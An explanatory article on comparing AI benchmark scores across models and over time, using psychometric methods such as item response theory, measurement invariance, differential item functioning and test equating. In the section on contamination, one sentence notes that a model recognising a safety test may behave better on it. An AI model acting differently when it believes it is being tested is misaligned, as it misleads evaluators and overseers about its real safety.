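# When AI capability and safety scores can and cannot be compared across time and models

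## What an AI evaluation score measures

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly or the share of harmful requests it refused. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, reports a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports two time horizons for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5: 138 minutes under one version of the test and 214 minutes under the next.

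People often compare evaluation scores to show that one model beats another or that models have become more capable or safer since last year. The comparison is sound only if the scores measure the same thing on the same scale. Psychologists and exam boards faced this problem long before there were AI models to test, since a school exam changes every year but its marks still have to mean the same thing. They developed theories of measurement invariance, which is whether a test works the same way for different groups of test-takers, and equating, which is how to put marks from two different tests on one scale.

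### What goes into a score

Most AI evaluations use a benchmark, a standard collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Each question or task is an item. It is tempting to read a benchmark score as a fact about the model, like its size. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that it is really an observation, which a model, a test and a way of running the test produce together on a particular date. In slightly simplified notation, his equation is:

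Y = h(θ(m, t); k, v, p, r, j) + ε

- Y is the score.
- m is the model and t the date of the test.
- θ (theta) is the ability or tendency that the test should reveal, in model m as it stood on date t.
- k is the benchmark and v its version. Together they settle which items the model faces.
- p is the prompts and tools.
- r is the computing budget, meaning how much computation the model may spend on its answers.
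- j is the grader: an answer key, a set of software checks, a person or another AI model.
- h is the rule that turns a level of θ into an expected score under all those conditions.
- ε (epsilon) is chance.

The last three conditions, p, r and j, make up the protocol, which is everything about how a test is run, including the number of attempts allowed, but not the test's items. Costa uses the equation to list what must stay constant or be corrected for before a change in Y can count as a change in θ. He does not fit it to data.

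*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, measures how much these things matter in practice. One of its examples is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that is among the simplest benchmarks to run. Four popular software packages for running it use four different prompts. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain with so few questions. The setup can matter more when a model works as an agent, because it then relies on a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

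A model's score can depend on when it was tested, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models serve the newest ones noticeably worse than established ones, and that the bugs tend to go away over time. A model tested in its first week may therefore score lower than it would a few months later.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats the model and scaffold together as the test-taker in agent benchmarks. An ability estimated from such scores therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

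### What the score is an estimate of

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 benchmark questions correctly. Its score of 86% is an exact record of those answers, but people report it because they take it as an estimate of something else. Statisticians call the specific quantity that a number is meant to estimate the estimand, and a benchmark score has at least two possible estimands.

In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. "Generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, illustrates the difference with results from 22 language models. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they also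 account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so rerunning the test would produce the same scores, and B is better on these 100 questions. But if A gets half of all such questions right, the number it gets right in a random batch of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A different batch could easily have reversed B's two-question lead.

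Sometimes a test is meant to measure performance on its own fixed set of questions, though most benchmarks are not. Wang mentions the theory test for a driving licence, where the authorities publish the questions and want people to know those answers.

Readers of a score usually want to know about more than either kind of accuracy. They want to know about a latent trait, such as reasoning, coding ability or safety, which is unobserved and can be inferred only from performance on items. This trait is the θ of the equation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes an imaginary coding benchmark that fails to measure its intended trait but does well on everything else. Its problems come from a popular tutorial website. The scores are stable and the rankings barely change between runs, but the best models are the ones that had the website in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory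 of the solutions. Adding another thousand problems from the same site would make the estimate more precise but no more useful as a measure of coding ability.

### From ability to percentage

To say anything exact about θ one needs a guess at the form of h. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, provides one for single items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* sets out the main versions, and the basic curve is:

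P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as the model's ability θ, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

If a model has ability θ = 1 and all items have discrimination a = 1, its chance of success on an easy item with difficulty b = −1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. On a hard item with b = 3, it is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. The same model can therefore score 88% on one test and 12% on another, so readers can infer very little about ability from a percentage without information about the items.

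### Ranking models and measuring the gaps between them

The same formula shows why it is easier to tell which of two models is better than to tell how much better it is. Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and their abilities rise in equal steps from 1 to 2 to 3. One test contains only the easy items above, and another contains only the hard ones.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Expected score, easy test | Expected score, hard test |
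|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Second release | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| Third release | 3 | 98% | 50% |

Both tests rank the models correctly, but neither shows that their ability rose in equal steps. Over time, the gains on the easy test shrink from 7 points to 3, so progress appears to slow, while the gains on the hard test grow from 15 points to 23, so progress appears to speed up. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this in terms of sensitivity, explaining that a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models well near that difficulty and poorly everywhere else.

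Measurement theorists sort scales by which statements stay true when the units change. An ordinal scale, such as leaderboard position, gives only order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also makes differences meaningful. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The Stanford chapter points out that a percentage is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but only an ordinal measure of ability until someone has fitted a model such as IRT and checked the fit.

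If the statistical model fits well, the improvement between releases can be measured independently of test difficulty. In the table, from the first release to the second, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rise from about 7.4 to 20 on the easy test and from about 0.14 to 0.37 on the hard one, a factor of about 2.7 in both cases. This works because every item has the same discrimination a, a special case named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If a varies from item to item, each item scales the gap between two models by a different factor, and the data no longer supply a common unit. Even in the Rasch case the zero is arbitrary, so a model with θ = 2 is not twice as able as one with θ = 1.

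Evaluators can check whether real benchmarks behave this well, and Stanford AIMS Lab observes that they can check it better for AI than for people. Unlike a person, who would remember a question after seeing it once, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times from a fresh start, which gives a direct estimate of its chance of success on each item.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The same classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, but gains on the old test carried over and were somewhat larger on the new one. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, considers this the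 general pattern of the ImageNet era, when model rankings replicated from one dataset to another but absolute accuracies did not.

Benchmark rankings are less reliable for language models because their training data is not controlled. A worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that current benchmarks produce contradictory model rankings, even when they aim to test similar skills.

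### What different comparisons assume

The simplest comparison gives two models the same test. If the items, version, prompts, tools, budget and grader are the same for both, a difference in Y comes from θ or from chance. This assumes that the items work the same way for both models (measurement invariance again) and that the shared protocol is fair to both. The second assumption is debatable for agents. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial scaffolds for measuring what the frontier can do, and the two approaches can give different results.

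When models take the same test, evaluators can detect smaller differences by comparing results on each problem, but they often don't. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems. For models that score around 50%, Wang calculates that a gap must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the two scores are treated as coming from separate tests. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging over many attempts at each, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems.

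When the same model takes two tests, as GPT-5 did at METR, θ is constant as long as the developer has not updated the model without announcing it. The difference in scores then reflects the tests, the way they were run, and chance, so GPT-5's extra 76 minutes are not evidence that it improved.

A trend line across many models and several years requires the most, because the model, the items and the protocol may all change from one point to the next. Its slope is meaningful only if h stayed the same or if someone worked out how the old scores relate to the new. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists the changes in how one well-known series was produced, the SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with three tools. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed one of the tools and turned off extended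 reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials. For Mythos and Opus 4.7 it averaged over 5 trials, at maximum reasoning effort. The models surely did get better over that period, but we can't tell from the published scores alone how much of the rise came from changes in the protocol.

The test items can also change. LiveCodeBench adds new programming problems over time, and according to the Stanford textbook, older models were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on 1,055.

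### Chance and changes in the test

Every score carries some error, so it is natural to hope that a large enough sample will take care of all this. It takes care of part of it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into its sources. With one prompt, and with only three of his terms kept, the formula looks like this:

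variance = (item variance)/N + (judge variance)/M + (run variance)/(N × M × R)

N is the number of items, M the number of AI judges that grade the answers, and R the number of times each judged item is run. More runs shrink the last term, and more items shrink both the first and the last. These two terms are sampling error, which an evaluator can reduce by paying for more items and runs. The middle term depends only on M, so with a single judge it stays the same however many items and runs are added.

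Messing computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two model answers they prefer, using AI judges in place of the voters. Each interval was based on one judge and one prompt. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the right value about as often as they should, but with 2,000 matches they contained it only 78% of the time. The additional matches narrowed the intervals without removing the small error caused by the choice of judge and prompt. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, disagreement between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

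Published margins of error often don't account for the choice of tasks. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly different. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. METR, by contrast, resamples tasks as well as runs. Its interval around GPT-5's original estimate of 138 minutes ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the later estimate of 214 minutes.

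Averaging over several judges or scaffolds helps produce one good estimate, but it doesn't fix a series of scores in which the evaluator replaced the judge halfway through. If the new judge is stricter, every later model loses points for a reason unrelated to its ability, so scores from before and after the switch are not comparable. More runs with each judge would make the drop look more certain without correcting for the change of judge.

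## Measurement invariance and why AI benchmarks can lack it

Keeping the items and the protocol fixed is not enough to make scores comparable, because an item can be easier for one kind of test-taker than for another of the same ability. A maths problem told as a long story is an everyday example. Pupils who are still learning the language lose marks on it even if they are as good at maths as their classmates. A test without such effects has measurement invariance. The standard definition comes from a 1993 paper by the psychologist William Meredith, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to AI models:

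P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

X is the score, θ is the latent trait and g is the test-taker's group. The equation must hold for every score, trait level and group. It means that once you know a test-taker's trait level, also knowing its group doesn't help you predict its score.

Groups may still differ on average. If one developer's models are better at coding, they should score higher on a coding test, and the test is invariant as long as they score like other models of the same coding ability. Readers can't tell from two leaderboard averages whether a gap reflects a difference in ability or a lack of invariance, because nobody observes ability (θ) directly.

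### Four levels of invariance

Full invariance is a lot to ask of a test, so psychologists check for it in steps. They usually start from a linear model of the score on one item or subtest:

X = α + λθ + ε

Here α is the intercept, the expected score of a test-taker with θ = 0. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of θ, and ε is everything else that affects the score, including chance. Researchers fit the model to each group and check how many of its parameters they can set equal across groups without making the fit much worse. Each level in the table adds a requirement to the level before it.

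| Level | What must match across groups | What the match permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which traits | Saying that the test has the same structure in both groups, but no comparison of scores |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) | Comparing gains or gaps inside one group with those inside another |
| Scalar | The intercepts (α) | Comparing the groups' averages |
| Strict | The variance of ε | Comparing the spread of scores, and applying one pass mark to everybody |

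Suppose one developer's models score 20 + 10θ on a 100-point coding test, where θ is ability, and another's score 28 + 10θ. Because the loadings are equal, a 10-point gain between releases means the same rise in ability at both companies. But the intercepts differ, so the second developer's models score 8 points higher than equally able models from the first. We can therefore compare the two companies' rates of progress, but not their latest scores.

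Strict invariance matters for pass marks. If the residual ε varies more in one group, its members who should fall just short of the mark will reach it by luck more often than equally able members of the other group. For right-or-wrong items in item response theory, equal loadings correspond roughly to equal discrimination, and equal loadings and intercepts together correspond roughly to equal discrimination and difficulty.

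Human personality tests fail the first level of measurement invariance when language models take them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models answered the BFI-2, a questionnaire that measures five traits. People's answers to questions about the same trait correlate, which is how psychologists know that there are five traits. The models' answers had no such structure. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a bias that reached 1.5 points on the answer scale. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent a questionnaire's items are with each other, was sometimes acceptable despite these problems.

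Measurement invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), language models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire while simulating particular people. In each of nine comparisons between pairs of models, 15 to 23 items had different loadings, so metric invariance failed.

### Rising IQ scores

Psychologists have already had to ask whether rising scores mean rising ability. Average IQ scores climbed in many countries during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade in the United States, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues asked whether the tests were invariant across cohorts, meaning that equally intelligent people from cohorts tested decades apart would get the same score.

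A reanalysis covered five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each with two cohorts that had taken the same test years apart. Invariance failed in all five, mainly at the intercepts. On some subtests, the later cohort scored higher or lower than its level on the abilities the test was supposed to measure would predict, so a rise in those abilities could explain some of the gains but not all of them. One proposed explanation for the rest is that later generations guess more readily when they don't know an answer, which raises multiple-choice scores without any extra knowledge.

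The same question applies to rising benchmark scores, with model generations in place of birth cohorts. Newer models may have had far more practice than older ones with multiple-choice questions or with the benchmark's format. Their scores would then rise more than their ability, even on an unchanged test.

### How to find items that favour one group

An item that breaks invariance has differential item functioning, or DIF. A widely used way to detect it is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which needs only a record of who got which items right. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, use it to compare chatbots with students on two exams. The steps are:

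1. Choose an item and two groups, a reference group (here the students) and a focal group (the chatbots).
2. For each test-taker, count the correct answers on all the *other* items. This "rest score" stands in for ability.
3. Drop anyone whose rest score falls outside the range that both groups cover, and sort the others into bands of similar rest scores.
4. In each band, count how many members of each group got the item right and wrong.
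5. Combine the bands into one odds ratio, OR = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T). A and B are the numbers in the reference group who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same for the focal group, and T is everyone in the band.
6. Check that the result is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

An odds ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a higher value means the item favours the reference group. The guidelines of the Educational Testing Service, an American exam organisation, class DIF as negligible if the ratio is below 1.5, moderate if it is from 1.5 to 2, and large if it is 2 or above. For ratios below 1, the same limits apply to the reciprocal.

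As an example, suppose that 40 models from each of two developers take a test, and that they fall into two bands.

| Band | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rest score | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| High rest score | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Each band contributes 150/40 to the numerator and 50/40 to the denominator, so the odds ratio is 7.5/2.5 = 3. The effect is large, but the significance test gives a p-value of only about 0.04 because 80 models is a small sample for this purpose. An evaluator who tested several hundred items and corrected for multiple comparisons could not flag this one.

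The formula averages over the bands, so it can miss an item that favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability. To catch those items, Zeinfeld and colleagues also fit a logistic regression in which the effect of group can change with ability. They check for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students, 50 times for each exam. Any item flagged in those runs is a false alarm. However, the 120 "students" in their chatbot group are 20 runs each of six models, and 20 runs of one model vary much less than 20 people do.

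### What counts as a group of models

Test designers usually check for DIF by sex or native language. The groups to check among AI models are less obvious. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that "LLM" covers a wide variety of architectures, so the same question may not mean the same thing for all of them. Models could also be grouped by developer, because a developer's models share training data and methods, or by whether they use extended reasoning, which probably helps more with a long calculation than with recalling a date.

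Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can take invariance between models for granted, mainly because developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects. Of its 14,042 questions, 1,763 are on law and 303 are on chemistry, so a 10-point improvement in law raises the overall score by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 0.2. A developer could therefore overtake a close rival by training on legal texts. Sühr and colleagues call it absurd to claim that such training would raise a model's "general intelligence".

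*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers, using the results of 81 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get models to do something harmful. A response passed only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score. The researchers matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of estimated refusal ability. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no DIF to set the threshold for flagging an item, and 13 items crossed it.

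HarmBench contains direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues scored each type separately and matched models on that score instead, only one of those items was still flagged. A plausible explanation is that the single overall score had matched models that weren't alike, since whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised it. But the separate scores come from the same items being tested and can hide real differences between developers, so the result doesn't rule them out.

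Groups of models can differ in average score without DIF. In the same study, closed models passed 77.6% of items and open models passed 50.7%, yet no item showed DIF between them.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study. It compared five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, with at least 1,800 models for each benchmark. Zheng and Yang estimated how much each item favoured particular families after adjusting for ability. They then kept the half of the items with the least DIF, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and used those items to rescore models that had not been used to choose them.

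The overall rankings barely moved, and at most 4.2% of pairs from different families changed places. But among the pairs whose scores were within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped order on four of the benchmarks. Random halves of the same tests, matched for subject and difficulty, typically reversed only 11% to 25% of these close pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF half reversed no more of them than a random half did.

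No family gained on every benchmark, so the tests don't consistently favour Qwen or Llama. Close pairs within the same family also swapped order more often than under random halves, although the effect was smaller, which suggests that part of it is unrelated to family. The low-DIF half isn't necessarily the better test. A reversal means that the order of two models depended on which items the benchmark included.

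*RankLLM* (2026) suggests that extreme family blind spots are rare. In results from 30 models on 35,550 questions, a single family dominated the failures on only 0.69% of questions. To count as dominant, a family had to account for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the models that failed. The analysis provides little evidence about milder DIF, because this threshold is very high and it didn't match models on ability.

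The most important grouping for claims about progress is by generation, but it is awkward to test because the Mantel-Haenszel test needs old and new models with similar scores. If every new model beats every old one, there are no models to match, and the data can't show whether the new models are more able or the items merely suit them better. Some overlap usually exists because developers release small models alongside large ones, but a small new model may differ from a large old one in more than its release date.

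### When a model has seen the items

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a failure of invariance in which exposure to the items defines the group. Take 100 equally difficult items and two equally able models, each of which gets 50% of unfamiliar items right. One of them has seen 20 of the items and gets 95% of those right. Its expected score is:

80 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.95 = 59

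The contaminated model scores 59 and the other model scores 50. Both have the same θ, so the 9-point gap comes entirely from exposure. The contaminated model would also outrank a clean model that scored 55, even though the clean model is better.

The bonus is larger for weaker models. With the same exposure, a model that gets 30% of unfamiliar items right would score 43, a bonus of 13 points, while one that gets 80% right would score 83, a bonus of 3. If a developer's old and new models had both seen the 20 items, a true improvement from 30% to 80% would appear as a rise from 43 to 83, which understates it by 10 points. If only the new model had seen them, the scores would rise from 30 to 83, which overstates the improvement by 3 points. Contamination therefore breaks metric as well as scalar invariance, so even gains are no longer comparable.

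With enough contaminated and clean models, a differential item functioning (DIF) test can detect partial exposure. Suppose the contaminated models have seen 20 of a benchmark's 100 items, and get 95% of those and 50% of the other 80 right, for a score of 59. Clean models with the same score get 59% of the exposed items right, which gives an odds ratio of about 13. They also get 59% of the other 80 right, so those items appear slightly biased against the contaminated models, though nothing is wrong with the items. Evaluators handle this with "purification", which means removing the flagged items, recomputing every model's matching score from the rest and testing again. Zheng and Yang ran three such rounds.

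If a model has seen all 100 items, purification can't help. The model scores 95, the test matches it with models that scored 95 without having seen the items, and no item stands out. A DIF test can detect only items that behave differently from the rest of the benchmark, so it can't distinguish a bias shared by all the items from ability. The Stanford textbook's imaginary coding benchmark, whose problems all come from one website, would probably pass a DIF test.

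To find a shared bias, evaluators need something from outside the test, such as newly written items. They can also try to equalize exposure by training every model on the test task before comparing them, an option that Sühr and colleagues note and that Zhang and colleagues use in their train-before-test method. This evens out practice with the type of task, but not necessarily memory of particular items.

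Exposure can affect safety scores too. A model that recognises a safety test as a test may behave better on it than an equally safe model that does not.

### The same test in another language

Translated tests allow an unusually direct check on invariance, because the same models can take both versions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 open models a set of 250 maths word problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 questions from a translated MMLU in seven languages. They fitted IRT models to each language separately.

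Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers had to separate this effect from changes in individual items. They took the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages and used them as an anchor to put item difficulties in English and the other languages on one scale. They then tested each remaining item for DIF, meaning that it had become easier or harder than the anchor implied. On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed DIF. Among these items, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the maths problems, at 63%.

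Discrimination was even less consistent across languages than difficulty. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the languages' rankings of the maths items agreed at 0.54 for difficulty in the simplest statistical model, but at only about 0.19 for discrimination. This failure is more basic than the shifts in difficulty, because discrimination (the items' loadings) has to match before averages can be meaningfully compared. The AI models tested all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the largest current models may cope better with translated questions. Like similar methods, this one also cannot detect whether translation made every item harder by the same amount. The anchor would absorb the change, and the models would simply look worse in that language.

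Yet the rankings of models were fairly similar across languages. Dhar and colleagues chose half the items by their difficulty in one language, then ranked models on that half in another language. This ranking had a median correlation with the ranking on the full test of 0.95 for the maths test and 0.88 for MMLU. Many items can shift in difficulty without changing the order of models much if the shifts affect most models alike.

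Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, shows what can go wrong when people compare average scores anyway. He tested ten open models for social bias with 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of a text. The score compares how likely each continuation is under the model, and 0.5 means no preference. The English average was 0.536. The translated average was lower in all 70 combinations of model and language, by 0.007 in Spanish and 0.030 in Hindi.

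The lower Hindi scores do not necessarily mean that the models are less biased in Hindi. Kumar found that rewording the English items typically shifted a model's average by 0.008, and the drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than that. But an individual item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording and only 0.23 with its score after translation. Poor translation explains little of this difference, since the correlation was still just 0.27 for translations that an AI judge considered fully faithful.

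In most languages, individual items also scored as far from 0.5 as they did in English. Two items that score 0.7 and 0.3 have the same average as two that score 0.5, so an average can fall towards neutral while preferences on individual items stay strong and some change direction. Kumar's data can't show whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether translation changed what the items express. In either case, the lower average doesn't show that the models are fairer.

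### Whether evaluators need invariance

One objection to this whole approach is that there are too few models, and they are too closely related, for methods designed for thousands of independent people. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Small samples also make IRT fits less reliable.

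Researchers can partly correct for this. Zheng and Yang divided the models by who had uploaded them and found that the same items favoured the same families in both halves more often than chance would predict. But with groups as small as 21 and 11 models, a statistical test will miss a lot of differential item functioning, so finding none is weak evidence of invariance. Experiments are often a better option for AI because, unlike with people, researchers can change the language, the order of the answers or the training data while holding everything else fixed. The test-takers then differ in only one known respect.

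Outsiders can run these checks only if they have the models' answers to individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish these answers by default.

A deeper objection is that the definition conditions on a trait θ that may not exist. Stanford AIMS Lab considers the meaning of "reasoning" for AI unresolved. In Stewart and colleagues' data, a statistical model with one refusal trait predicted held-out responses clearly worse than one with three. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, which is odd if they all measure a single safety trait. Capability looks more unified. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor across six benchmarks, but it wasn't enough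 on its own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model one capability number, cites an analysis in which a second dimension separates Claude models, which are strong at coding and weaker at vision and maths, from other models.

The definition still applies if θ is a list of traits instead of one. Zheng and Yang adjusted for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability and still found family effects. But with enough dimensions, almost any difference between groups can count as one more trait. A model with extra legal training shows DIF on MMLU's law questions if θ is general ability, but may show none if θ also includes legal skill. Evaluators can't use statistics to choose between these descriptions, because the choice depends on what they want the score to mean. Under either description, the overall MMLU score is a poor measure of that model's general ability.

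Finally, a leaderboard may only need to rank models. Sühr and colleagues accept that a benchmark can do this and drive competition without measuring intelligence or anything else. The evidence supports them for broad rankings. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by estimated general ability, controlling for factors such as who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there.

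At the very top, however, only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. Some of this is expected, because the leaderboard also rewards benchmark-specific skills, which the estimate of general ability leaves out. Still, together with Zheng and Yang's near ties, it suggests that rankings are least dependable for comparing the best models and close rivals, which are the comparisons that attract the most attention. A ranking alone also can't support a claim that models improved twice as fast this year, or that one has crossed a safety threshold.

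## Equating and weaker ways of linking two tests

To measure how much models have improved, rather than just rank them, an evaluator needs all the scores on one scale. This is difficult when a harder benchmark replaces one that has become too easy, because the old models have scores on one test and the new models on the other. Exam boards deal with this by converting scores. Any method of relating scores on one test to scores on another is called linking. Equating is the strictest kind, after which scores from the two tests can be used interchangeably.

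### Two ways to convert a score

Suppose a group of models takes both an old test and a new one. On the old test their mean score is 60, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10. On the new test the mean is 48 and the SD is 12. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of SDs from their means:

old-scale score = 60 + (10/12) × (new score − 48)

A score of 72 on the new test is 24 points, or two standard deviations, above the mean. Two standard deviations above the mean on the old test is 80, so 72 on the new test equals 80 on the old. Adding only the 12-point difference between the means would give 84, which is too high because scores on the new test are more spread out.

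The straight line can give impossible scores at the extremes, such as converting a perfect 100 on the new test to 103 on the old one. Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching percentile ranks. If a score of 72 is at the 97th percentile on the new test, its equivalent is the score at the 97th percentile on the old test. In symbols, the equivalent of a new score x is G⁻¹(F(x)), where F gives the percentile of a score on the new test and G⁻¹ gives the old score at that percentile. The two methods agree when the two score distributions have the same shape.

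Equipercentile equating needs far more test-takers than linear equating, because it estimates a whole distribution instead of two means and two standard deviations. With 20 models, each model accounts for five percentile points, so the conversion moves in jumps. Exam boards smooth out such irregularities. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes this smoothing as accepting a little bias in return for less random error.

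Both formulas will work on any two columns of numbers, so whether a conversion means anything depends on the tests. Moses points out that one could align two sets of random numbers this way, and the converted scores would predict nothing.

### What the two tests must have in common

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) uses a now-standard list of five requirements for equating. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, are a useful test case.

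The first requirement is that both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or set of abilities. MMLU-Pro covers similar academic subjects to MMLU, but Costa notes that it has a different selection of questions, has different answer options and requires more reasoning. He doesn't regard it as a new form of the same test. A model that recalls facts well but reasons poorly would probably do relatively better on MMLU than on MMLU-Pro.

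The tests must also be equally reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than measurement error, so it depends on who takes the test. If every leading model scores about 90% on an old benchmark, much of the remaining difference between their scores may be measurement error, while a harder benchmark spreads the scores out. The two benchmarks are therefore least likely to be equally reliable for the best models, which is also when evaluators most want to replace the old one. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats an old piece of testing lore that a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it offers a better chance of a lucky high score. A developer whose model has to reach a pass mark could choose a less reliable benchmark for the same reason.

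Symmetry requires the formula for converting new-test scores to old-test scores to be the exact reverse of the formula for converting old to new. Linear and equipercentile equating both meet this requirement for any pair of tests, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

Equity means that test-takers of any ability should have no reason to prefer one test over the other. The developer of a model with strong reasoning would almost certainly have a preference between MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

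The last requirement, population invariance, is that the conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers one uses to compute it. The conversion between the ACT and the SAT, the two main American college admission tests, differs for men and women. Moses reports that this is largely because maths makes up 25% of the summed score on the ACT but 50% of the combined verbal and maths score on the SAT. Two AI benchmarks with different shares of maths or law could similarly have different conversions for models from different developers. An evaluator can check for this by computing the conversion separately for each group, and Dorans and Holland give a measure of how far the results differ on average. Costa had only six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, too few to divide into groups.

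Moses adds a sixth requirement, that both tests run under the same conditions. For exams, these conditions include timing, instructions and whether students work on paper or on a computer. For AI models, the conditions are the protocol, so two runs of the same 500 software tasks with different scaffolds fail this requirement.

No pair of real tests meets all of these requirements perfectly, and Moses describes them as aspirations. But some pairs come much closer than MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Partly to prevent cheating, the US Army made several versions of its Alpha intelligence test during the First World War, assigning questions to each version at random. An AI evaluator could similarly split one large pool of questions at random into two tests and run both with the same protocol.

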